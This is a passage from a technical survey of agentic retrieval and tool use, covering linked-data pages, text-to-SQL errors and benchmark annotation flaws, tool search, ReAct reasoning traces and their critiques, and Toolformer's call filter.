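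Volpini, Raad and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence on websites in *Structured Linked Data as a Memory Layer for Agent-Orchestrated Retrieval*. Many sites include machine-readable facts in the code of their pages, in a format called JSON-LD, with links to data about related entities. The researchers made three versions of the pages for 158 entities on four sites: plain HTML, HTML with JSON-LD, and an "enhanced" version that wrote out the facts about linked entities as readable text. They asked 349 questions, both with a single search and with an agent that could also follow links and search the underlying graph. A second model scored each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

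| Page version | Single search | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain HTML | 3.62 | 4.36 |
| HTML with JSON-LD | 3.89 | 4.40 |
| Enhanced page | 4.69 | 4.70 |

The agent helped substantially on plain pages but made no difference on enhanced ones. It followed at most one link per question on average, so it traversed little of the graph. A seventh condition, an agent with even richer pages, scored 4.85, not a statistically significant improvement over 4.70.

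The improvement depended heavily on what the original pages lacked. For an outdoor-gear shop, plain pages with a single search already scored 4.92, and enhancing them did not change the score. For a Salzburg tourism site, where facts such as opening hours were mostly in the graph, enhancing the pages raised the score from 2.19 to 4.92.

The reported effect sizes may be unreliable for several reasons. The reference answers came from the same graph that supplied the text of the enhanced pages, which favors those pages. Volpini and colleagues work for WordLift, the company whose platform they tested. The agent could reach the graph and the single search could not, so the gain of 0.74 on plain pages combines the effect of controlling the steps with that of having more data. The setup also put JSON-LD at a disadvantage, because the system indexed only about the first 20,000 characters of a page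 and the JSON-LD typically began around character 18,500. The paper also reports the gain from JSON-LD as 0.17, although the two averages differ by 0.27.

Still, both studies found that copying a graph's facts into the text in advance let a single search do about as well as an agent. This works for direct relations but would not work for a chain of owners five levels deep, because the indexing program would have to write out every chain a user might ask about.

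### Exact execution, uncertain translation

Symbolic tools, such as calculators, code interpreters, databases and logic solvers, apply fixed rules to input in a formal language. They carry out long procedures without error, which is what language models are least reliable at. The model only has to translate the question into the tool's language.

Luyu Gao and colleagues developed this idea for arithmetic in 2022 as program-aided language models. A model using chain-of-thought may set up a problem correctly but get the multiplication wrong. In the program-aided method, the model writes a short Python program and an interpreter runs it. For the Treasury question, the program would list twelve numbers and add them. The sum would be correct as long as the model had copied the right numbers.

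In 2023, Liangming Pan and colleagues introduced Logic-LM, which uses a symbolic solver for deduction. The language model translates a problem into formal facts and rules, and the solver works out what follows. If the solver rejects the input as malformed, the model gets the error message and tries again.

A rule can be well formed and still wrong. Take "Only approved suppliers may ship parts." The correct translation is

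$$\forall x\,\big(\text{MayShip}(x)\rightarrow\text{Approved}(x)\big)$$

which means that anyone who may ship has approval. A model might reverse the arrow, so that anyone with approval may ship. Now add the fact that Brightcell has approval and ask whether it may ship. Under the correct rule, the answer is undetermined, since there may be other requirements. With the arrow reversed, the solver returns a valid proof that Brightcell may ship. Nothing in the proof is wrong except its starting point, and the solver produces no error message for the model to react to.

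Databases have the same weakness, and researchers have studied it in much more detail. A relational database keeps data in tables, and programs query it in a language called SQL. Turning a question into SQL is known as text-to-SQL. Suppose someone asks, "Which model saves the most gasoline?" In simplified form, one query for this is:

```
SELECT model FROM cars ORDER BY mpg DESC LIMIT 1
```

The query sorts the cars by miles per gallon, from highest to lowest, and returns the first. It looks right and runs, but it returns the wrong car, a Citroën, because this database stores miles per gallon as text. Databases sort text character by character, which puts "9" above "46" because 9 is greater than 4. Converting the column to numbers first gives the correct answer, a Mazda.

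The example comes from *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), which examined a standard set of 508 test questions. The benchmark's human-written reference answer was the wrong query and the model under test had produced the correct one, so automatic scoring counted the model's answer as a mistake.

*TAHOE* (2026) separates queries that the database rejects from queries that run but return the wrong data. If a query is rejected because of a misspelled column name, the harness can pass the error message back to the model. A query that uses `LIMIT 1` when two items tie for first place runs without an error but returns only one of them.

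Better engineering has nearly eliminated rejected queries in some systems, so most of the remaining failures are the harder kind, queries that run but return wrong results. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) describes a system that checks each query against the database's actual tables and columns. Only 13 queries still failed to run, but 174 ran and returned results that did not match the reference. The paper estimates that 60 to 70% of those 174 grouped or totaled the data at the wrong level, such as by country when the question was about each supplier. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) reports that asking the model to correct its own queries did not fix this kind of failure when it answered astronomers' questions from a sky-survey database.

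Another common safeguard is to generate many queries and trust the most frequent result, though this won't catch a misreading that the model repeats in every query. Liu and colleagues tested a system that generated 50 queries per question, grouped those that returned the same result, and answered from the largest group, or declined to answer if that group was too small. They set the minimum group size so that the system would answer about 10% of all questions wrongly, according to the benchmark's labels. Two SQL experts then checked the answers from two of the models by hand and found that the models had answered 20.0% and 17.2% of questions wrongly.

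Sometimes the model can't translate the question into SQL correctly because the database doesn't contain the necessary information. For example, a café's order table may have a status column in which 4 means a voided order, but this is explained only in a memo. A query that adds up all orders will then overstate revenue, however well the model knows SQL. In *SynthCorp*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) generated seven artificial companies with rules of this kind in their documents and wrote 256 questions about them. Three models failed when they had only the list of tables and columns. Retrieving one document raised accuracy by 9 to 17 points, and letting the model search in several steps added another 12 to 20.

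The designers deliberately put the rules in documents, so some gain from reading them was inevitable. The second increase is more interesting because a fixed pipeline that fetches one document before writing the SQL would miss it. This is one of the clearer cases for choosing steps at runtime, since the need to look up what status 4 means may become clear only after the model has looked at the data.

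It is hard to determine how good current text-to-SQL systems are overall. On BIRD, the most popular text-to-SQL benchmark, *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports 76.4% on the test set. *LuthorSQL* (2026), which pairs a small specialized model with a slower agent, reports 68.0% for the small model, with 77% on simple questions and 44% on challenging ones. These scores are not enough to establish that the first system is better or that about a quarter of its answers are wrong.

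An audit by Jin and Zhu (2026), *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, undermines both conclusions. They found that 52.8% of 498 BIRD questions had an error in the question, the reference query or the accompanying notes. For example, one question is about enrollment in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query also counts kindergarten. In another benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow, 62.8% of the 121 questions with public answers had errors.

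They then corrected 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to first. The rankings before and after correction correlated only weakly (0.32). The audit covered BIRD's public development questions because the test questions are secret, but there is little reason to expect the test questions to have far fewer errors. An eight-point lead on BIRD is therefore weak evidence that one system is better than another.

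Newer benchmarks use several databases and more realistic tasks. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (March 2026), the best agent answered 57% of questions correctly on its first attempt. In 90% of its failures, it made a wrong plan or carried out the plan incorrectly, and in the rest it usually selected the wrong data. Later that year, the best agents on the SynthCorp questions matched the reference programs in up to 94% of runs, after allowing for differences in format. The two sets of questions differ too much for these results to measure progress. Zhang and colleagues also found that all three models still failed on harder questions that combined several events.

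Combining tools adds a source of error that neither tool has alone. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research* has 380 questions designed to test this. For example, a company may want to know how much it spent with the battery maker whose workers are on strike in Rotterdam. The model has to find the firm's name on the web and use it as a filter in the SQL query. A common mistake is to find the right firm but leave out the filter, which gives the total for all suppliers. When the database query comes first, the model can get the right supplier but then search the web for battery strikes in general and report a prominent story about a different company.

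*Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 eight attempts at every question. When the web search and the database query were independent and the model only had to compare the two lists, it succeeded at least once on 93% of the questions. When the search result had to go into the query, that share fell to 62%. On the 120 hardest questions, the leading models in the test, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 50 to 54% at least once, but their average success rate per attempt was below 30%. These models are older than the strongest models of late 2026, so current scores may well be higher. The gap between solving a question once and solving it reliably matters more in practice, because a user normally runs a question once.

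### Choosing from a large set of tools

With a handful of tools, every description fits into the context, and each is worth wording carefully. In the supplier run, the model searched for payments under the parent firms' names. If the database tool's description had included "payments are recorded under the subsidiary that issued the invoice", the model would probably have queried the graph first.

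Putting every tool description in the model's context stops working when there are thousands of tools. At an assumed 300 tokens per description, 50 tools take up 15,000 tokens, which is manageable. A set of 16,000 tools would take up 4.8 million tokens, several times the million-token window of GPT-6 Astra.

The solution is to treat the descriptions as another collection to search. In the system that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepAgent*, built, a program computes an embedding $E(d_i)$ of each tool's documentation $d_i$ in advance. When the model needs a tool, it writes a request $q_s$ in ordinary words, such as "find the cast of a film". The program then returns the $k$ tools with the most similar documentation:

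$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{retrieved}}=\underset{\tau_i\in\mathcal{T}}{\text{top-}k}\;\text{sim}\big(E(q_s),E(d_i)\big)$$

Retrieval of text chunks uses the same cosine similarity, and in both cases the closest match may not be what the task requires. A second model shortens long documentation before it enters the context.

Li and colleagues compared searching for tools during the run with searching once beforehand, based on the user's question. They also tested the system with the correct tools already supplied, which shows how much the success rate drops when the system has to find them itself. The scores are success rates in percent.

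| Benchmark | Number of tools | Correct tools supplied | One search beforehand | Search during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 16,000 | 69.0 | 53.0 | 64.0 |
| ToolHop | 3,900 | 51.3 | 37.0 | 40.6 |
| TMDB (films) | 54 | 89.0 | 34.0 | 55.0 |
| Spotify (music) | 40 | 75.4 | 43.9 | 50.9 |

Searching for tools during the run was better on all four benchmarks. The reason is much the same as for multi-hop questions. The model may not know that it needs a currency converter, for example, until it sees a price in yen. The biggest gain, 21 points, was on the film benchmark, which has 54 tools, and the smallest was on ToolHop, which has 3,900. These results don't support Li and colleagues' claim that the advantage was largest with large tool sets.

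Finding the right tools remained a serious problem, and it was worst on the film benchmark. The system solved 89% of those tasks when given the right tools, but 55% when it had to find them among only 54. Li and colleagues didn't test putting all 54 descriptions into the context. At 300 tokens each, that would take about 16,000 tokens, so for a set this size it would be worth trying before building a tool search.

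## Reasoning traces in the ReAct experiments

In the supplier run, the model wrote a short thought before each call. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced this pattern. Until then, researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. Models using chain-of-thought reasoned without looking anything up, while models that browsed the web or played text games issued commands without writing out their reasons.

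Yao and colleagues mainly claimed that when a model combines reasoning with tool use, its thoughts lead to better actions and the tool results lead to more factual reasoning. They also argued that people can read the trace to see why the model acted. However, thoughts could help the model without accurately explaining its behavior.

### Thoughts as actions

An agent without thoughts chooses from a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, such as searching and answering, based on its working memory, here called the context $c_t$. ReAct enlarges the set of actions:

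$$\hat{\mathcal{A}}=\mathcal{A}\cup\mathcal{L}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all pieces of text. A tool call $a_t$ returns an observation, so the next context is $c_{t+1}=(c_t,a_t,o_{t+1})$. A thought $\hat a_t$ returns no observation, so the next context is $c_{t+1}=(c_t,\hat a_t)$. The thought doesn't change the world directly, but it can affect what happens because the model computes its next action from a context that includes the thought.

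The enlarged set is far too big to explore by trial and error. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible thoughts of 20 tokens. Yao and colleagues therefore started with Google's PaLM-540B, which could already write sensible English, and left its parameters unchanged. They put a few solved examples in the prompt, and the model continued in the same format.

To answer questions using Wikipedia, the model had three actions. `search` returns the first five sentences of the page with a given name, or suggests similar names if there is no such page. `lookup` returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given string, and `finish` submits the answer. These tools were deliberately weaker than a normal search engine, so that the model would have to work out what to look for.

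The table shows a shortened version of a human-written example, one of six in the prompt. The question is about the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to find that area, then its elevation range. | search[Colorado orogeny] | Mountain building in Colorado and nearby areas |
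| 2 | This doesn't mention the eastern sector. | lookup[eastern sector] | It extends into the High Plains. |
| 3 | I need the elevation of the High Plains. | search[High Plains] | One of two distinct land regions |
| 4 | I need the High Plains in the United States. | search[High Plains (United States)] | They rise from around 1,800 to 7,000 ft. |
| 5 | That is the answer. | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | none |

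The prompt for a baseline called Act is the ReAct prompt with the thoughts deleted from all six examples. Act and ReAct therefore had the same questions, tools and example searches, so any difference between their scores should come from the thoughts. Deleting the actions and observations instead of the thoughts gives a chain-of-thought prompt.

### Small gains on questions, larger gains in games

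HotpotQA is a set of multi-hop questions, scored here by exact match. FEVER is a set of claims that the model must label as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, scored by accuracy.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain-of-thought, most common of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
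| ReAct, then sampled chain-of-thought | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Sampled chain-of-thought, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct beat Act on both datasets, but by only 1.7 and 2.0 points. Yao and colleagues also ran ReAct on 500 random HotpotQA questions to compare PaLM with GPT-3, and PaLM scored 29.4%, up from 27.4% in the main experiment. A score near 28% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so a shift of that size is unsurprising. Comparing two methods on the same questions removes some of this noise, but a 1.7-point gap is still weak evidence that thoughts helped with retrieval.

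On HotpotQA, ReAct also scored lower than the same model answering without reasoning or tools. The weak search tool probably explains much of the gap. Looking things up helped more on FEVER, where a false claim may differ from a true one in a single detail.

The last two rows of the table show methods that combine the model's memory with search. The first runs ReAct and, if there is no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER, samples 21 chains of thought and takes the most common answer. The second samples the chains first and runs ReAct if no answer appears in at least half of them. By the definition of agentic RAG used earlier, code decides when to switch in both methods, although Yao and colleagues describe the model as deciding.

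These combinations gave the best scores, although most of the HotpotQA improvement came from sampling. Taking the most common of 21 sampled answers scored 33.4 without any search, and adding ReAct raised that by only 1.7 points. On FEVER, adding ReAct raised the score by up to 4.2 points. Systems trained specifically for these tasks still scored far higher, with 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on FEVER.

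Training made a bigger difference. With prompting alone, ReAct was the worst of four methods on the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM. The researchers fine-tuned these models on 3,000 ReAct runs that had ended in a correct answer, and ReAct became the best of the four. The fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on Act runs also worked much better than fine-tuning on chain-of-thought or plain answers, so a good part of the gain came from learning to search.

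Thoughts helped most in ALFWorld, a text game in which the model carries out household tasks such as putting a clean knife on a countertop. With the best of six prompts, ReAct completed 71% of 134 games, compared with 45% for Act. ReAct averaged 57% across its prompts, and even its worst, at 48%, beat Act's best. On WebShop, a simulated online store, ReAct bought a product that met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 tasks, compared with 30.1% for Act.

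One failed Act run suggests why the gap was larger in the game. The model picked up a knife and tried to clean it before going to the sink. The game returned "Nothing happens", and the model kept cycling through useless commands. In the ReAct run of the same game, the model wrote that it had the knife and next needed to go to the sink, then went there. Games can take more than 50 steps, so the model has more to keep track of than in a search of seven steps or fewer.

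### Two hundred hand-labeled runs

To test whether ReAct's reasoning was more factual than chain-of-thought's, Yao and colleagues randomly drew 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA runs from each method and sorted all 200 by hand. The first two columns of figures below are shares of the correct or incorrect runs. The last two are estimated shares of all runs, calculated from each method's exact-match score. For example, ReAct answered 27.4% of questions correctly, so 6% of its correct runs is about 2% of all its runs.

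| Label | ReAct | Chain-of-thought | ReAct, all runs | Chain-of-thought, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a sound trace | 94% | 86% | 26% | 25% |
| Correct, with a hallucinated trace or facts | 6% | 14% | 2% | 4% |
| Incorrect, reasoning error | 47% | 16% | 34% | 11% |
| Incorrect, failed search | 23% | none | 17% | none |
| Incorrect, hallucination | 0% | 56% | 0% | 40% |
| Right answer, worded differently from the reference | 29% | 28% | 21% | 20% |

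Yao and colleagues cite the false positives in the second row as evidence that ReAct is more factual, but the sample is too small to show which method has fewer. ReAct had 3 false positives in 50 runs (6%), and chain-of-thought had 7 in 50 (14%). If the two methods had the same true rate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 32% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 1 to 17% for ReAct and 6 to 27% for chain-of-thought.

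Hallucination accounted for about 28 of 50 chain-of-thought failures and none of about 50 ReAct failures. That difference is much too large to be chance, but finding no cases in a sample that size is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7% for ReAct.

The labels also need careful reading because the same label can cover different kinds of error. In one ReAct false positive, the question was whether the board game *San Marco* or *About Time* came out first. The search for "San Marco" returned a district of Venice, and the search for "About Time" found nothing. The model then wrote, without support, that *About Time* was a 2013 film, concluded that *San Marco* came first, and was marked correct. In a chain-of-thought false positive, the error was a logical slip. The model correctly dated Vanderbilt University to 1873 and Emory to 1836, wrote that Vanderbilt was therefore older,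 and then answered "Emory".

The figure of 0% may also be slightly too low. One published example of a right answer with different wording is about the nationality of the man who developed the dictator game, an economics experiment. The model named Amos Tversky and answered "Israeli", while the reference answer was "Israel-American". Economists usually credit the game to Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, so this run appears to contain a factual error that the label doesn't show.

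In the estimates for all runs, ReAct nearly eliminated a kind of failure that affected about 40% of chain-of-thought runs, but reasoning errors and failed searches increased by almost as much. Under either method, about a quarter of runs reached a correct answer with a sound trace. In one frequent reasoning error, the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions in a loop. The researchers suspected this happened because the program always picked the most probable next token.

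This comparison supports the claim that tool results make reasoning more factual. It does not show that thoughts help, because chain-of-thought had no search tool, and access to Wikipedia could explain the entire difference. Act could also search Wikipedia, but its runs contain no written reasoning to label.

### Whether thoughts improve the next action

The argument that thoughts improve actions assumes that the right action is often hard to infer from the context. For example, after the model picks up a knife in ALFWorld, the context contains dozens of locations, several commands and the original task, but only some of this matters for the next action.

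One premise of the ReAct experiments is that a language model is more likely to choose the right action after it writes down an intermediate conclusion. The mechanism is the same as in chain-of-thought arithmetic, where writing out the intermediate steps makes a correct answer more likely.

A conclusion that the model writes in a thought also has to be right, because it stays in the context even if it is wrong. Yao and colleagues tested a restricted version of ReAct in which thoughts could only break down the goal and restate the current subgoal. In one run, the model wrote "I need to find a clean knife", picked up a dirty one, and repeatedly tried to put it on the countertop without washing it. With its best prompt, this version completed 53% of games, compared with 71% for full ReAct, which suggests that the content of thoughts matters.

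The model must then act on what it has written. In one ALFWorld game, a person edited two thoughts in a failing run, and the model then completed the task. This shows thoughts can change actions, but it is a single case.

A final premise is that thoughts written between actions should be better than thoughts written at the start, because the model can base them on what it has observed.

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) challenged these last two premises. They kept the ALFWorld games and changed only the solved examples in the prompt. In one test, they moved all the thoughts to the start of each example. In another, they replaced the thoughts with a placebo, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step". They also varied how closely the examples matched the task. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati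 (2025) added the Act baseline and WebShop in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*. The table gives the later paper's ALFWorld success rates, in percent.

| Model | Act | ReAct | Thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | Both examples from another type of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
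| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 6.6 |

GPT-4 provided the strongest evidence against ReAct, completing 16 of 60 games with thoughts and 42 without them. Three of the four models also did better with all the thoughts at the start. Verma and colleagues concluded that the gains came from the similarity between the examples and the task, not from the placement or content of the thoughts.

The placebo results don't fully support this. ReAct beat Act on two models, GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude 3 Opus, and the placebo lowered the score on both. Claude's successes fell from 34 of 60 games to 18, which is unlikely to be chance. The placebo did no harm on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, but the real thoughts had not helped those models. This pattern would make sense if the content of thoughts mattered only for some models.

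Similarity between the examples and the tasks cannot explain the original ALFWorld result either. Close examples were clearly necessary, since every model's score fell below 7% when both examples came from another type of task. But Yao and colleagues used the same examples for Act and ReAct, removing only the thoughts for Act. Similarity was therefore equal in both conditions, and ReAct still completed 71% of games to Act's 45%. The later experiments do show, however, that this advantage doesn't carry over reliably to other models.

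Some failures in these tests may have had little to do with reasoning. GPT-4o scored zero in ALFWorld under every prompt because it wrote explanations before its commands, and the program could not read commands in that form. On WebShop, Bhambri and colleagues found success rates below 10% for every model and prompt, compared with 40% in the original experiment. Rates that low make it hard to detect any effect of thoughts.

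Verma and colleagues tested planning tasks and deliberately left out HotpotQA and FEVER. These tasks differ in how much the model can plan before it acts. In ALFWorld, every game of one type has nearly the same plan, which is to find the object, take it, clean or heat it if necessary, and put it down, so the model can write the plan before its first move. In the Achebe example, the model could not name the college in a thought until the first search had returned it, although a plan with placeholders would partly solve that problem.

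### Models trained to think between calls

All these experiments used models that learned the format from a few examples in a prompt. Developers now train models to reason between calls. *ReSearch* (2025) did this for multi-hop questions with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs, and needed no human-written thoughts. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes MiniMax models trained first on runs with thoughts between the actions and then with reinforcement learning. Dependence on closely matched examples is therefore much less of a concern for current systems than it was for ReAct.

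Recent experiments often test the narrower question of whether the harness should keep earlier thoughts in the context or delete them once the model has acted. MiniMax (2025) compared the two on its M2 model. Keeping the thoughts raised the score from 31.4 to 44.0 on BrowseComp, a set of web questions with hard-to-find answers, and from 67.9 to 75.7 on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the score rose only from 67.2 to 69.4.

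Many users' harnesses were discarding the thoughts, partly because a widely used programming interface couldn't send them back to the model, so MiniMax published these figures. But the company trained M2 with its earlier thoughts in the context, so deleting them gives the model input unlike anything in its training. Some of the drop may come from that mismatch and not from losing useful information.

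Other tests found smaller benefits. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports gains of about 2 to 5% from keeping thoughts on a multi-turn tool-calling benchmark. *DeepTool* (2026) trained a model to reason between tool calls, and keeping its thoughts helped on all seven benchmarks. But in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), keeping earlier reasoning lowered the average score on three of four conversation tasks, such as persuading someone to donate money.

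Usually only some of the old thoughts matter. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) tested this on office tasks. The score was 0.87 with every thought kept, 0.67 with every thought deleted, and 0.87 with only the latest thought kept. In a separate test where the model had already written its code to disk, deleting the thoughts didn't change the score, but the model wrote more than twice as much new reasoning afterwards. A thought seems most useful when it contains something that isn't recorded anywhere else.

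Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, developed a way to find the thoughts that an agent can do without. They take a successful run, delete one thought, and measure how much less likely the model's original actions become. For an action $a$ of $M$ tokens and a context $h$, the measure is the average log-probability per token:

$$\ell(a\mid h)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\pi_\theta(a_m\mid h,a_{<m})$$

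If $h$ is the context with the thought and $\tilde h$ the context without it, the loss is $d=\ell(a\mid h)-\ell(a\mid\tilde h)$. Suppose every token of a search request has a probability of 0.9 with the thought. If the probability falls to 0.85 without the thought, $d$ is about 0.06, and the thought hardly mattered. If the probability falls to 0.3, $d$ is about 1.1. The method removes a thought only if $d$ stays below a threshold for the current action and every later one.

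In the supplier run, the thought "Check payments to those three subsidiaries" would probably be dropped, because the graph had just returned their names and the next query was obvious. The preceding thought, that the question was about subsidiaries and not the parent firms, would probably be kept.

Cheng and colleagues then trained a model with 9 billion parameters to skip the unnecessary thoughts. Compared with standard training, it used 62.0% fewer reasoning tokens on DeepSearch, a set of knowledge questions, with about the same success rate. On three other benchmarks, the reduction ranged from 32.3% to 80.2%. ReAct's Wikipedia examples include a thought before every call, but these results show that a model doesn't need that many. They don't show that it could do without thoughts altogether, because the procedure always keeps the first one, which often contains the plan.

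*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) includes a more direct successor to the Act baseline, testing an agent on visual puzzles with and without a tool for writing down thoughts. Removing the tool lowered the share of puzzles solved within two attempts from 57.50% to 51.75%, a statistically significant drop, and cut the cost by 32%. The agent without the tool still outperformed plain chain-of-thought, which solved 30.00%, so most of the agent's advantage came from other parts of the system, such as dividing up the task and running code to check solutions.

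For search agents, the effect seems to depend on training. *Learning to Program Retrievals* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared search methods on seven question sets, using models with an optional "thinking mode" for long reasoning. Each group of methods was run with the setting that performed better, which was on for methods that rely on prompting and off for methods that train the model to search. A trained agent still writes some reasoning between searches with the mode off, so this compares longer reasoning with shorter reasoning. One plausible explanation is that training had already taught the model the search habits that an untrained model has to work out at length each time.

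Long thoughts can also lead an orchestrator away from a tool it needs. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes runs in which turning on thinking changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In one kind of failure, the model did a calculation in its thoughts, got it wrong, and never called the code tool. In another, it reasoned that an online document was probably inaccessible and gave up without searching. In a third, it wrote a strong prior belief about part of the question into its query and so searched for confirmation of that belief. Without thinking, the same orchestrator sent a neutral query and found the answer in one call.

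## When a tool call is worth making

The formal model of an agentic run assigns a cost to every action, so a tool call is worth making if it raises the expected score of the final answer by more than its cost. Developers can't measure that increase from a single run, because the run either includes the call or doesn't. They still need to estimate it, because a model learns when to call tools from examples of calls that helped.

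### Toolformer's filter

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) estimated the value of a tool call from the model's own predictions. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search engine, and a second language model that answers factual questions.

To avoid paying people to write training examples, Toolformer showed GPT-J a few demonstrations and had it propose tool calls to insert into ordinary web pages. A program computed the probability that GPT-J would start a call at each position in a text, kept the most likely positions, sampled several calls at each one, and ran them all.

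Many of these calls were useless, so the last step was a filter. It measures how well GPT-J predicts the words after position $i$ when some extra text $\mathbf z$ comes before the passage:

$$L_i(\mathbf z)=-\sum_{j=i}^{n}w_{j-i}\,\log p_M(x_j\mid\mathbf z,x_{1:j-1})$$

This quantity is called the loss. The $x_j$ are the tokens of the original page and $p_M$ is the probability that GPT-J assigns to them, so a low loss means GPT-J gave the real continuation a high probability. The weights $w$ fall from 1/3 on the first token to 1/15 on the fifth and are zero after that, so a call has to help almost immediately.

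Let $L_i^+$ be the loss when $\mathbf z$ contains the call and its result. Let $L_i^-$ be the loss with no call or the loss with the call but no result, whichever is lower. The filter keeps the call if

$$L_i^--L_i^+\geq\tau$$

In the sentence "The Nile has an approximate length of 6,853 kilometers", a call placed just before the number could ask for the length. If the loss is 3.1 with no call, 2.9 with the question alone, and 0.8 with the question and the answer, the gain is 2.9 − 0.8 = 2.1, which passes a threshold of 1. (Schick and colleagues measured a gain of 2.08 for this sentence.) With natural logarithms, a fall in loss from 2.9 to 0.8 means the typical probability of each token rises from about 5.5% to 45%.

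Comparing with the question alone means that information in the call's own wording doesn't count toward the gain. If the call had been "Is the Nile 6,853 km long?", the question would have lowered the loss before any result arrived, so the gain would have been close to zero.

Even a useless result can lower the loss. On a page that read "Catch this fast train to success!", a Wikipedia search returned an article about a 1971 song and lowered the loss by 0.92, just below a threshold of 1. The filter also left few examples for some tools. At that threshold, it kept about 61,000 examples with Wikipedia searches but only 994 with calculator calls.

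### What the calls added

Schick and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on the pages with the surviving calls and results inserted. They then tested the new model with calls enabled and with calls disabled, which they did by setting the probability of starting a call to zero. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, judged leniently. On WebQuestions, for example, the correct answer only had to appear in the model's first 20 words.

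| Test | Calls disabled | Calls enabled | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (statements with a missing fact) | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic problems) | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |

With tools, the model beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger, on the first two tests. It fell short on WebQuestions, where it mostly used the Wikipedia search. Schick and colleagues blame the simple search engine, which often returned poor matches, and the model's inability to try another query. Tool calls explain only part of the improvement in arithmetic over the original GPT-J. GPT-J scored only 7.5 on ASDiv, lower than the new model with its calculator off, apparently because training on calculator calls and their results had taught the new model some arithmetic.

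These results also depend on a change to how the program picks tokens. Normally, the model would start a call only when the marker that opens one was the most likely next token. Schick and colleagues started a call whenever the marker was among the ten most likely. On T-REx, this raised the share of questions with a call from 40.3% to 98.1% and the score from 47.8 to 53.5.

Under the normal rule, the model was partly calibrated, meaning it tended to call a tool on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. It scored 44.3 on the questions where it made no call, well above its average of 34.9 with calls disabled, so without tools it would have scored only about 21 on the questions where it did make a call. Under the looser rule, it scored just 22.5 on the few questions where it made no call, so it was no longer skipping the easy ones.

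The looser rule can still be better if the penalty for each call is small enough. Per 100 questions, the first 40 calls added 12.9 correct answers, or about one for every three calls. The next 58 calls added 5.7, or about one for every ten. If a correct answer is worth 1 and each call subtracts 0.02, as in the supplier example, the extra calls are worth making. If each call subtracts more than about 0.1, they are not. Toolformer's training did not include a penalty for making calls.

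The scores measure factual recall, and Schick and colleagues did not test whether the answers agreed with what the tools had returned. The filter doesn't check whether a tool's result is true. If a web page gives an outdated population figure, a tool that returns the current figure makes the page's next words harder to predict, so the filter drops the correct call.

Toolformer also could not chain calls, which is a larger limitation for retrieval. The program sampled each call independently, so the training data contained no examples in which one result led to the next query, and the tests allowed at most one call per question. To complete "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for", a model should get today's date and then look up his club on that date, but Toolformer could make only one of these calls. It made three of the five decisions in agentic retrieval: whether to call a tool, which tool to call,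 and what query to use. It could not reword a query after a poor result.

### Calls that pay off later

Immediate gain is the wrong measure for a sequence of calls. In the earlier question of when Achebe's university opened, suppose the model gives "1948" a probability of 5% before searching. The first search returns his biography, which names University College, Ibadan, and the probability rises to perhaps 6%. The second search finds the opening date and raises the probability to 95%. The first search lowers the loss by $\ln(6/5)\approx0.18$ and the second by $\ln(95/6)\approx2.76$. A threshold of 1 would discard the first search, although it supplied the name the second needed.

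The causal value of a document $d$ takes the later steps into account:

$$V(d)=\mathbb E[R\mid d\text{ kept}]-\mathbb E[R\mid d\text{ removed}]$$

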